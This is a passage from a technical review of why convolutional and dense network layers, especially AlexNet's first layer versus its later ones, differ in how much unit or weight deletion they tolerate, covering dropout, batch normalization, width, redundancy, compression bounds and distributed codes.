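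The networks trained on true labels are the better comparison for AlexNet, and they withstood damage about equally well whether the dropout rate had been 0.1 or 0.3. Either a little dropout is enough, or most of the robustness came from something else, such as the ease of the task. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because none of its three dropout rates was zero.

### Adding dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer

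In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) came closer to a controlled comparison in a convolutional layer. They trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The basic version had dropout only in its two hidden dense layers. In a second version, they also dropped half the feature maps in the fifth convolutional layer at each training step.

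They ablated one unit at a time and measured the damage to each category separately, because averaging over all categories hides most of it. In the basic version, removing a fifth-layer unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in this layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10%, and the largest drop was about 50%.

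With dropout in the fifth layer, the largest loss that removing a unit caused in any one category became much smaller for all of that layer's units. Information about a category was spread over many units instead of concentrated in a few. This is good evidence that dropout changes how much a convolutional layer depends on individual filters, since Zhou and colleagues changed nothing else in the design.

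The change lowered overall accuracy by 2% and made removing a single unit from the fourth layer more harmful to particular categories. Zhou and colleagues describe the second effect as compensation. It suggests that dropout can shift a network's dependence on individual units to the layer before, instead of simply reducing it.

If the same thing happens when only the dense layers have dropout, dropout may have made some of AlexNet's convolutional layers more fragile. It would then widen the gap between early and late layers both by protecting the dense layers and by weakening those convolutional layers. But the experiment showed greater fragility one layer back, and it gives no evidence that the effect would reach the first layer, which is five layers before the first dense one.

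The experiment also removed only single units. Spreading a category over many units makes each unit less important, but a network could still fail quickly once a large share of those units is gone.

### What dropout leaves unexplained in AlexNet

Cheney and colleagues did not test a copy of AlexNet trained without dropout, so their explanation that dropout makes the dense layers robust remains a plausible guess. Those layers are also by far the widest hidden layers and the closest to the output, and either property could also explain why they tolerate so much damage.

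Dropout also explains the results of some tests better than others. Silencing whole units in a dense layer closely resembles dropout, and in this test the dense layers held up better than the second to fifth layers, which declined almost linearly. Deleting scattered weights differs from dropout because each unit loses a different set of inputs.

The dropout explanation fits the first dense layer less well. Dropout in this layer sets some of its outputs to zero, which trains the second dense layer to work with missing inputs. The first dense layer takes its inputs from the fifth convolutional layer, where AlexNet has no dropout, so it never trained with any of that layer's feature maps removed. Yet it tolerated the loss of 80% of its weights about as well as the second dense layer did. Dropout may still have helped indirectly, because damage to the first dense layer makes its outputs unreliable,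 and the second had learned to work with unreliable inputs.

AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers tolerate random deletion far better than its first, although none of the four had dropout. Dropout could therefore hardly explain this difference, which makes up most of the contrast between early and late layers. It could explain the further increase in robustness from the convolutional to the dense layers.

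The late layers of the VGG-16 that Li and colleagues pruned also tolerated pruning very well, although that network had no dropout. The digit networks in which Morcos and colleagues compared two equally wide layers seem to have had no dropout either, since the training details list them separately from the networks that did. That comparison is probably the clearest case in which early damage does more harm and neither dropout nor a difference in width can be the cause, though the networks are small and the task is easy.

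### Robustness from batch normalization

Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization had a clearer effect than dropout. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without, and removed feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust.

Feature maps were also much less selective in networks with batch normalization than in those without it, where many maps were active mainly for one category. Yet each map in the batch-normalized networks carried more information about the categories in total. A map can do this by responding to several categories at different strengths. If several maps carry information about each category, losing one of them should do less harm.

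Dropout probably played no part in this result. The training details for these convolutional networks include the number of passes through the data and the size of every layer but don't mention dropout, and the paper's dropout experiments all used dense networks. However, the paper does not explicitly say that the convolutional networks were trained without dropout.

The result is weaker evidence about the first layer, because in their main cumulative test on this type of network, Morcos and colleagues removed feature maps from only the last three layers. If they did the same here, batch normalization made the late layers more robust, which could widen the contrast with the first layer.

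Batch normalization did not remove the contrast between early and late layers. Morcos and colleagues found early units more important in two convolutional networks that used it, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. They compared the damage per unit removed, though, not per fraction of a layer removed.

Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to the five convolutional layers of their scene network and also found that single units mattered less to particular categories. Accuracy stayed about the same, whereas dropout had lowered it. But they ablated units by zeroing their weights and biases, which generally does not silence a unit in a network with batch normalization, so part of the difference between their two networks could come from the ablation method.

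### Dropout on first-layer filters

If dropout protects a layer, one could try using it on the first layer too. Designers seldom do, partly because they use dropout to reduce overfitting, and the first convolutional layer has few weights to overfit with. In an earlier network for ImageNet, Hinton and colleagues reduced the error from 48.6% to 42.4% by dropping half the units in just one late layer, the dense sixth hidden layer.

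Dropout also reduces the number of units available at each training step. Srivastava and colleagues advise that if a layer works best with n units, it should have at least n / (1 − p) when trained with dropout. By this rule, a first layer that works best with 96 filters should have at least 192 at p = 0.5.

Srivastava and colleagues still tried dropout throughout a convolutional network with three convolutional layers and two dense ones. They used lower rates near the input, dropping 10% of the input values, 25% of the outputs of each of the first two convolutional layers, and 50% in the layers after that. The table shows error rates for photographs of house numbers and for the two CIFAR sets. The figures without dropout come from comparable networks, some of which other researchers trained.

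| Data | No dropout | Dense layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.95% | 3.02% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 14.32% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 41.26% | 37.20% |

Adding dropout to the convolutional layers reduced the error in all three cases, and on both CIFAR sets it helped more than dropout in the dense layers had. Srivastava and colleagues think it works by giving the dense layers noisier inputs, which keeps those layers from overfitting. They did not ablate the trained networks, so the results show that a network can learn well with dropout after its first layer, but not whether dropout makes that layer less fragile.

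There is good reason to doubt that ordinary dropout teaches a convolutional layer to survive lost units. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) found in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* that applying it to feature maps in a network that locates people's joints in photographs mostly slowed training and did not prevent overfitting. Ordinary dropout decides at random, separately for each position in a map, whether to remove the value there. Neighbouring values are usually similar, so when one is removed, the values around it still carry nearly the same information. *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) gives the same explanation.

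In AlexNet, a second-layer filter takes input from a 5 by 5 window in each first-layer map it reads. Ordinary dropout at p = 0.5 would leave about 12 of those 25 values on average, so the second layer would almost never have to work without any information from a given first-layer filter, as it must when an experimenter deletes that filter.

Tompson and colleagues solved the problem with SpatialDropout, which randomly keeps or drops each map as a whole. It improved performance, especially on a data set of fewer than 4,000 training images. But they applied it late in the network, just before a series of layers that act like dense layers at each position. Zhou and colleagues also dropped whole maps, in AlexNet's fifth layer. Neither experiment shows what dropping whole maps would do in the first layer.

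The penalty formula suggests that dropping whole first-layer maps during training would spread each orientation and colour over several filters. With the number of filters fixed at 96, the layer could then detect fewer distinct patterns, and accuracy might fall, as it did when Zhou and colleagues dropped whole maps in the fifth layer. One could test this by training versions of AlexNet with whole-map dropout in the first layer and several different numbers of first-layer filters, then deleting filters at random. If the first layer became about as robust as the third, the way people train these networks would partly explain its usual fragility.

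### Self-repair in language models trained without dropout

Language models show that a network can compensate for missing parts even if it never trained with parts missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a transformer with 7 billion parameters trained without any form of dropout, including the kind that skips whole layers. They gave it prompts that it could complete with a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with that layer's output for other prompts.

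To see how the rest of the model responded, they measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next word. In their examples, when they ablated an attention layer with a large contribution, a slightly later attention layer contributed much more than usual. In their first example, layer 20 partly made up for the loss of layer 18. The other attention layers hardly changed.

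Many of the model's dense layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to the score and a later dense layer subtracts 40% of that, so together they add 3. If we ablate the attention layer, the dense layer has nothing to subtract from, so the score drops by 3 rather than 5, even if no unit holds a copy of the lost information.

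McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer reduced the score by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They had expected the opposite, because ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use the missing output. The network usually compensated for only part of the lost contribution.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar in the ordinary operation of language models. They compared what successive layers add to the running total that skip connections carry through a transformer. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 in some cases. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. It was absent at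 the start of training and developed gradually.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed the size of one layer's contribution and observed how the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. This resembles self-repair, although they caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

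The two families without this pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, both have dropout in their designs, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason. That would fit the co-adaptation argument, since a layer can't reliably correct its neighbour's output if random parts of that output keep disappearing. Dropout would then prevent one source of compensation while encouraging another, the spreading of information over many units. But Patrawala and colleagues did not train matching models with and without dropout, and the families differ in other ways.

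These results concern transformers with skip connections, which let information bypass an ablated layer and reach the layers that compensate for it. AlexNet has no skip connections, so if its first layer loses a filter, later layers can compensate only by using the output of the remaining first-layer filters.

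## How width produces spare units

AlexNet's two hidden dense layers have 4,096 units each, almost 43 times the number of filters in the first layer. Width could protect a layer even without dropout. If the next layer responds to an average over many units, losing some of them at random hardly changes that average, just as losing half the respondents at random hardly changes the result of a large opinion poll.

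### Averaging over units

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a theorem. They begin with a network that has one hidden layer of N units and whose output is the average of the units' contributions:

ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Here x is the input, wᵢ is unit i's incoming weights, σ is the function that turns the unit's input into its activity, and aᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight. Ablating the network means keeping M of the N units and dividing by M instead of N, which scales up the remaining units' contributions to make up for the missing ones.

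They proved that after ordinary training, with high probability, this changes the network's expected squared error by at most

C × (√(log M / M) + √(α(D + log N)))

The step size α sets how far each training example moves the weights, and D is the number of parameters that describe a unit. C is a constant that grows with the length of training but does not depend on M or N. The second term is negligible if α is small enough. The first term depends only on how many units are kept, so keeping 1,000 units out of 2,000 is as safe, by this measure, as keeping 1,000 out of a million.

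The proof relies on the units being nearly independent. They start with independently drawn random weights, and during training each unit affects the others only through the network's output, to which it contributes a tiny share. After training, the units therefore still resemble independent draws from a single distribution, and any M of them chosen without regard to the outcome of training form a smaller sample from it. Random ablation chooses units this way, but removing the most important units does not.

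A simpler formula shows how much width could matter. If independent contributions have a standard deviation of 1, the average of M of them typically misses the true mean by 1/√M. Half of AlexNet's first layer is 48 filters, and half of a hidden dense layer is 2,048 units:

| Units left | Sampling error, 1/√M | With the logarithm, √(log M / M) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.144 | 0.284 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.061 |

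By the simpler formula, the error is 6.5 times as large in the first layer. The error may be even larger, because each second-layer filter takes input from only 48 of the 96 first-layer maps. Removing a random half of the maps leaves each filter with about 24 inputs, which gives an error of 0.204.

Width reduces only this random error. It does not prevent the drop in the next layer's total input, which Cheney and colleagues did not correct in AlexNet.

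### Why the theorem does not cover AlexNet's first layer

The theorem for one hidden layer allows training to change the incoming weights, but it covers units that feed directly into the output, whereas AlexNet's first layer feeds into seven more layers. Shevchenko and Mondelli also proved a version for deeper networks, in which every hidden layer has N units and at least M remain in each. That version keeps the first and last layers' weights fixed at their random starting values.

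They made this assumption because the first and last layers in their model change at a different rate from the layers between them, which makes the first and last layers harder to analyse. They expect a better proof could do without it. But the current theorem describes a first layer of random filters, whereas training has turned AlexNet's first-layer filters into detectors for particular edges and colours.

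The bound for deeper networks also depends on the number of input values, d. It grows with √((d + log M)/M), so it is informative only if M is much larger than d. A single first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 363 pixel values, and the layer has only 96 filters. The theorem also assumes a separate weight for every connection, but a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image.

Shevchenko and Mondelli dropped the restriction in their experiments and trained every layer. They then removed half the units from each hidden layer and rescaled the rest. With 3,200 units per layer, the error rose from under 2% to about 3% on handwritten digits, and from under 14% to under 16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 inputs were features from the convolutional layers of a pretrained VGG-16, so the networks did not have to learn edge detectors from pixels.

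The damage shrank quickly as the networks became wider. With 12,800 units per layer, the error rose by only 0.35 percentage points in a network with one hidden layer trained on digits, but by 3.6 points in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. These results support the idea that width makes a network more robust. However, the experiments widened all the hidden layers together and removed half the units from every one at once, so they do not show whether a wide first layer is as robust as an equally wide late one.

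### Random subsets of a wide last layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied only the last hidden layer. They kept a random subset of its units, set the others to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. They tried 500 random subsets of each size.

| Task | Network | Units in the last hidden layer | Random units enough for almost 100% training accuracy |
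|---|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | Dense, five layers | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 1,024 | about 200 |

The networks still classified almost every training image correctly after losing a random 80% to 90% of the units in these layers. Above the sizes in the last column, a random subset of units did about as well on new images as a complete network of the same width as the subset. The gap between the error and its limit shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units, as it would if each unit added another independent measurement of the same features.

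Doimo and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the activity of the whole layer from a random subset of its units. The predictions were almost perfect, and the small errors looked like independent noise. Many of the units could therefore be pruned and were nearly redundant, even though the networks had been trained without dropout.

The last hidden layer also has an advantage unrelated to its width. Its units feed directly into the category scores, with no ReLU in between that could output zero when its input weakens. If random deletion halves every score, the ranking of the categories stays the same, apart from the effect of biases.

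### When the spare units fail to appear

Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), reports that spare copies appeared only when the network trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and reached zero error on its training images.

The copies also took time to form. A Wide-ResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the images. Over the next 20 passes, random subsets of 128 and 256 of its units reached zero error too. Stopping when the full network first reached zero error would have left it with fewer spare units.

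Doimo and colleagues did not find the copies on ImageNet. They widened a ResNet-50 until its last hidden layer had 8,192 units, four times the usual number, but the network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Even a random subset of 4,096 units could not reproduce the rest of the layer the way subsets had in the smaller tasks.

This is a problem for any explanation of AlexNet's robustness that relies on copies. AlexNet's dense layers have 4,096 units each. But the network is much less accurate than ResNet-50, which was trained on the same 1,000 categories, so it is very unlikely to have fitted its training images perfectly. It may still keep most of its accuracy when many dense units are deleted, because that is easier than keeping a complete copy of the layer's information. But these results give no reason to expect thousands of interchangeable units in those layers.

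The number of spare units in a layer also depends on the width of the rest of the network. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow Wide-ResNet-28, the network's error on new images stayed about the same, and the extra units did not become useful copies. In a DenseNet, another type of convolutional network, they fixed the last layer at 128 units and widened the layers before it. Spare units appeared in the last layer, and 16 of its units, chosen at random, were enough to classify more than 99.5% of the training images correctly. A layer's own width may therefore be a poor guide to how many of its units it can lose.

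### Counting prunable and redundant units

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) drew the distinction between prunable and redundant units in *Frivolous Units*. They trained networks at a quarter, a half, one, two and four times their normal width and counted both kinds of unit at each width. The networks included a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, as well as a small AlexNet and a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10.

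To count prunable units, they removed random units until 20% of the network's answers had changed. To count redundant units, they used principal component analysis to find how many combinations of units explained 95% of the variance in a layer's activity, and treated the remaining units as redundant.

They summarized the results with a gain g, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. If g is 2, these units' share of the network stays the same. Suppose g is 2.5 and a network has 100 units, of which 40 are prunable. Doubling the width gives 200 units, of which 100 are prunable, so the prunable share rises from 40% to 50%. The number of units that are not prunable also rises, from 60 to 100. A wider network can therefore use some of its extra units even when the number of spare units grows faster than the width.

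The gain stayed above 2 in every experiment except those on redundant units in the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet-56 networks that had memorized random labels. In untrained networks with independent random weights, the expected gain is exactly 2, so training accounts for gains above 2.

Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored versions of the images) had only modest effects on these trends in the small AlexNet, whether Casper and colleagues used them separately or together. This seems to conflict with the finding that copies need weight decay, but the two groups set different standards. Casper and colleagues allowed a fifth of the answers to change, while Doimo and colleagues looked for subsets of units that could replace the entire layer. A network trained without weight decay could meet the looser standard and fail the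 stricter one.

Dropout had a modest effect in this comparison, which shows that networks can develop many spare units without it. Dropout may still protect AlexNet's dense layers, because the comparison measured the growth of spare units across whole networks, not accuracy after heavy damage to one layer.

Casper and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a layer's depth and its share of spare units. If late layers were robust only because they had more spare units, we would expect a clear trend. However, their prunability measure counted every position in a convolutional feature map as a separate unit, and removing single positions, as ordinary dropout does, is less disruptive than removing whole filters. Their redundancy measure treated each map as one unit and also showed no consistent trend with depth.

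They also widened a single layer in the middle of Inception-v3. The number of prunable and redundant units rose only in that layer. Widening a layer can therefore give it spare units, at least when the rest of the network is already wide. The same test on the first layer would be more relevant.

### Copies that the network cannot afford to lose

A layer can contain exact copies of its units and still be fragile. Casper and colleagues showed this by building a wide network from a narrow one. They duplicated every unit in the last hidden layer and replaced each outgoing weight θ with two weights, ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where b is a large number. The two weights add up to θ, so the output does not change.

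Suppose a unit has activity 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 6 to the output. With b = 97, the two copies get weights of 50 and −47. Together they contribute 2 × 50 − 2 × 47 = 6, as before. Deleting the second copy raises the contribution to 100, and deleting the first lowers it to −94.

The table compares this with other ways to add a second unit without changing the output.

| Second unit | Outgoing weights | Both present | Second deleted | First deleted |
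|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, opposing weights | 50 and −47 | 6 | 100 | −94 |
| Copy, equal weights | 1.5 and 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy, unused | 3 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unrelated unit, unused | 3 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the two units are redundant because their activity is identical. Neither is prunable when their weights are opposing. In the last row, the second unit is prunable because the output doesn't depend on it, but it isn't redundant because its activity is unrelated to the first unit's.

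An experimenter could delete one of the opposing copies and restore the output exactly by changing the other's outgoing weight to 3. Ordinary ablation doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so researchers who measure correlations or count principal components can overestimate how much random deletion a layer will survive.

Training probably doesn't produce such extreme weights. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 50² + 47² = 4,709 for the opposing copies and 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 for the equal ones, a ratio of more than 1,000. The dropout penalty on squared contributions differs by the same factor. Weight decay and dropout therefore both discourage copies that the network cannot lose, which may help explain why Doimo and colleagues found replaceable subsets only with weight decay.

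Casper and colleagues changed only the spread of the random starting weights in their small AlexNets. With some settings, wider networks tolerated much more random ablation. With others, they gained less robustness but developed more redundant units. So in trained networks, as in constructed ones, more redundancy does not always make a network easier to prune.

### Returning a layer to its starting weights

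In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved a network's random initial weights, trained the network, then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. They left the other layers as trained and did not retrain the network.

Their first network classified handwritten digits and had three hidden dense layers of 256 units. Resetting the first layer badly damaged accuracy, while resetting any later layer had almost no effect. The first layer had as many units as the other hidden layers and more weights (784 × 256 = 200,704, against 65,536 for each of the others), so a shortage of units or weights can't explain its importance.

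The researchers varied the width of all the hidden layers together and averaged the damage from the reset over every layer except the first. As the networks became wider, this average fell clearly on handwritten digits and less on the harder CIFAR-10. They suggest that a wide network has more capacity than an easy task requires, so the first layer can hold most of what the network has to learn, while later layers do little more than mix its outputs at random.

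Larger weight changes during training do not seem to explain why the first layer suffers more damage. The distance each layer's weights moved did not obviously predict which layers could be returned to their initial weights without damage. If larger updates near the input caused the damage, it should also decrease gradually with depth, but the researchers saw a sharp break after the first layer.

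A layer with its starting weights still has all its units, and each one passes on a random mixture of its inputs. If the layer is wide enough, those mixtures together preserve much of the information in the inputs. A deleted layer, whose weights are all zero, passes on nothing that depends on the image.

A layer's starting weights also differ from other random weights because the rest of the network adjusted to them as they gradually changed during training. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer replaced the weights of any one layer in the digit network with newly drawn random ones, accuracy fell to chance. Resetting a layer to its starting weights therefore measures how much the network relies on what training changed in that layer, rather than how many units the layer can lose.

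Resetting layers one at a time also overstates how many are dispensable. In a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers, each layer after the first could be reset alone, but resetting all of them together did serious damage. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so up to about half the layers could be reset at once.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, more of the early layers were sensitive, but the late ones still tolerated the reset. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread through the network, often at the start of a stage, where the skip connection also has to change the size of its input. Many other blocks worked even with fresh random weights, probably because the skip connection carried most of the signal. The damage also depended on the task. Resetting one of these blocks raised the error, on average, from 8.54% to 8.74% in a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10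 and from 34.74% to 38.54% in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Compression bounds for wide networks

El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder proved in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (December 2025) that sufficiently wide trained networks contain much smaller networks that compute nearly the same function. Their result requires the network's weights to stay within certain limits, but unlike the theorem on averages, it assumes nothing else about how the network was trained and almost nothing about the data.

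The method randomly replaces a layer's weights one at a time. A weight w becomes w/p with probability p, and zero otherwise. The average replacement is p × w/p = w, so to a first approximation the change has no effect on the loss on average. The smaller remaining effect depends on how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. At each step, the algorithm picks the weight with the smallest expected change in loss and makes the random replacement, repeating this for about 99% of the layer. Roughly a fraction p of the weights survive.

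For a layer with many inputs and few outputs, the proof requires that

outputs / inputs ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − α) / α) × δ × (c₁ / c₂)²

Here α is the share of weights that the algorithm processes, about 0.99, and δ depends on the acceptable error. The constant c₁ limits how much any layer can stretch its input, and c₂ limits the size of individual weights relative to the size of the layer. A layer must therefore have many units and also feed into a much narrower layer.

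El Cheairi and colleagues measured c₁ ≈ 5.5 and c₂ ≈ 28.4 in TinyBERT, a small language model. If AlexNet had similar values and we kept half the weights, the right-hand side would be about 0.0004 × δ. AlexNet's output layer has 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so its ratio of outputs to inputs is 0.24. Its second hidden dense layer has as many outputs as inputs, so its ratio is 1. Unless δ is very large, neither layer comes close to meeting the condition.

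AlexNet's first layer expands its input from three colour channels to 96 maps, and the next layer expands those to 256. The bounds also cover layers that expand their input, but only if the following layer shrinks it again. El Cheairi and colleagues extend both results to the removal of whole convolutional filters under similar conditions. AlexNet's first layer neither shrinks its input nor comes before a layer that does. This is consistent with its fragility, but a layer that doesn't meet these sufficient conditions may still be compressible.

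The theorem also only shows that a good smaller network exists. The algorithm searches for harmless replacements and enlarges the remaining weights. An experimenter who deletes weights at random does neither, so a layer could satisfy the theorem and still be fragile under ordinary ablation.

### Experiments that change the width of one layer

El Cheairi and colleagues come closer to the question about the first layer, because their simulations changed only the number of units there. One network predicted house prices from eight measurements, and another classified small images of digits. They also tested a convolutional network on digits, varying the number of 3 by 3 filters in the first layer and keeping 16 filters in the second. They then pruned the first or second layer to about 37% of its original size.

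The measured difference between the outputs of the original and pruned networks shrank steadily as the first layer became wider, and the pruned networks also performed better. Extra first-layer units therefore seem to make it easier to find ones to remove. However, this difference was divided by a factor based on how strongly the layers stretch their inputs. If that factor was larger in wider networks, the division would account for part of the decrease. The better performance of the pruned networks is more direct evidence, though wider networks may have performed better before pruning as well.

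Widening the first layer does not guarantee protection. Even the widest intrusion detector in *Input-Layer Starvation* lost much of its performance when pruned uniformly.

Width can make some kinds of damage worse. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) tested perceptrons with 64 to 1,024 units per hidden layer by flipping random bits in their stored weights. When each bit had a one in 100,000 chance of flipping, the widest network lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on handwritten digits, while the narrowest was hardly affected. Each unit that follows a wider layer sums more inputs, so more corrupted weights affect it. If the resulting errors tend to have the same sign, they accumulate instead of cancelling. Deletion is less dangerous because it can only set a weight to zero, whereas a flipped bit can turn a small weight into a very large one.

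*Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026) reports an exception to the usual order of the layers in a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses. The network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and ten outputs. The researchers deleted the smallest weights from one layer at a time.

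| Layer | Outputs | Weights | Accuracy with 50% deleted | Accuracy with 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 256 | 200,704 | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| Second hidden | 128 | 32,768 | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Output | 10 | 1,280 | 91.0% | 86.4% |

The intact network scored about 92.2%. The narrow output layer was the most fragile even though it was the last, as we would expect if size mattered more than depth. But the second hidden layer was more robust than the first, which had twice as many units and six times as many weights, so neither width nor depth alone explains the order of fragility. The paper suggests that the second layer tolerated pruning because it had learned a compact code with little redundancy. This explanation is not convincing, because low redundancy would normally make a layer less tolerant of pruning.

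### Separating width from depth and dropout

AlexNet's first layer differs from its hidden dense layers in width, depth and dropout, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

Comparing the second and fifth convolutional layers is more informative, because both have 256 filters and neither has dropout. Removing a random half of the weights did much more harm in the second layer than in the fifth. Something other than the number of filters must explain the difference, such as the number of layers that follow or the larger number of weights per filter in the fifth layer.

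The contrast between the first and late layers also appears in networks whose hidden layers all have the same width, such as the digit network of Morcos and colleagues. Zhang, Bengio and Singer also found that the first layer was the critical one in networks with equally wide layers, though their test did not remove any units. So the first layer can be more important even without a difference in width.

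Width could still increase the contrast between the first layer and the late layers. By the sampling argument, random deletion should damage a layer of 96 filters more than one of 4,096 units, and widening the first layer did reduce pruning damage in small networks. The argument fits AlexNet particularly well where robustness steps up between the convolutional and dense layers, because width rises there from 256 to 4,096. However, dropout begins at the same point and could also explain the step.

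To separate the two, one could train AlexNets with dense layers of 256 and 4,096 units, each with and without dropout, and delete the same fraction of units from each. For the first layer, one could vary only the number of filters, from 96 to several hundred, and compare the networks at equal fractions and at equal numbers of surviving filters. If the damage depended only on the number left, that would support the averaging explanation. If deleting half the filters did as much damage to a layer of 384 as to a layer of 96, the extra filters would have become either additional features that the network needs or copies that it cannot lose without adjusting the next layer.

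## Why spreading information over many units is not the same as having copies

Late layers might also survive ablation because of how they encode information. In a local code, the simplest kind, each item has its own unit, so one unit means "cat" and another means "truck". In a distributed code, many units together represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) drew this distinction in *Distributed Representations* and argued for distributed codes. Supporters of these codes have long believed that they degrade gracefully, meaning that performance falls gradually as units fail. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives the usual reason, that losing one of the many units that represent a concept does not destroy the concept.

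Hinton and colleagues removed single units from a small network that had learned arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words. The network had 20 middle units between the letters and the meanings, and each unit took part in many words. The intact network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests (1.4%), and the errors were spread over several words. With a local code, in which each middle unit represents one word, removing a unit would have lost one word completely and failed 5% of the tests.

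However, this network had more than a distributed code. It had 20 on/off units, although five are enough to give 20 words different patterns. Its meaning units were also connected to each other, so they could pull a damaged pattern back towards a familiar one. In 83 of the 140 failures, they settled on the exact meaning of a different word. AlexNet has no learned connections within a layer to repair a pattern this way.

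### Four codes for eight classes

A smaller example shows how spreading information over many units differs from having spare units. Suppose a layer has to pass on enough information for the rest of the network to identify which of eight equally common classes an image belongs to. The rest of the network, which we call the readout, stays fixed when we delete a unit.

With one unit per class, the readout outputs the class whose unit is active. If we delete a unit, no unit is active for inputs from its class, so the readout outputs nothing for them and accuracy falls to 7/8.

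Three on/off units can also encode eight classes, as the patterns 000 to 111. This code is distributed, since all three units help to represent every class. If we delete the first unit, the pattern 110 becomes 010, and the readout gives the wrong class. The same happens to every class whose pattern starts with 1, so accuracy falls to one half.

We can protect the three-unit code by storing each bit in three units and reading it by majority vote. Losing any one of the nine units then doesn't reduce accuracy. Losing two at random halves accuracy if both stored the same bit, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise has no effect.

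We can also protect against the loss of a unit without making copies. We add three units to the original three, one for each pair of bits, and each is active when its two bits differ. Any two classes then differ in at least three of the six units, so a readout that picks the class with the closest pattern is still right after the loss of any one unit.

| Code | Units | Accuracy after losing one unit | Classes lost |
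|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 8 | 87.5% | 1 |
| Three bits | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| Three bits, each stored three times | 9 | 100% | 0 |
| Three bits and three comparisons | 6 | 100% | 0 |

The compact distributed code is the most fragile of the four. Spreading information over many units therefore protects a layer only if the code has more units than it needs and the readout can use the extra ones.

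AlexNet has one layer with a purely local code, the output layer, which has one unit per category. When Cheney and colleagues deleted output units, accuracy fell linearly, because each deletion made one category unavailable. They used this result only to check that their software worked.

### Information the readout cannot use

*Shannon observables* offers a way to measure how much information a layer would lose with a unit. The average degree of vulnerability is

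v = Σ I(Xⱼ; Y | all other units) / I(all units; Y)

Here I(all units; Y) is the information the whole layer carries about the class Y, which is 3 bits for eight equally common classes. Each term in the sum is the information unit j adds once we know the activity of all the other units.

In the three-unit code, each unit adds 1 bit that the others lack, so v = 3/3 = 1. In the nine-unit and six-unit codes, v = 0. It is also 0 with one unit per class, because if seven units are silent, the eighth must be active. Deleting a unit from that code destroys no information, but the fixed readout still loses an eighth of its accuracy because it has no rule for choosing the deleted unit's class when the other seven are silent.

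A companion measure, the average degree of redundancy, counts how many units can each supply a typical piece of information alone. In the six-unit code, only one unit reveals the first bit on its own, so the bit has no copy. Comparing two other units still recovers it. *Shannon observables* demonstrates the same point with the Hamming code, an error-correcting code that protects four bits with three check bits.

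The researchers also tested the vulnerability measure on small dense networks for recognizing handwritten digits, in which three of the hidden layers had five units each. Deleting units with higher vulnerability tended to do more damage (rank correlation 0.72). In some networks, they applied dropout to one unit at a time in a chosen layer, which cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. Deleting one of its units then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks. Redundancy rose only moderately in the earliest of the three layers, so training seems to have protected that layer without giving every unit several copies.

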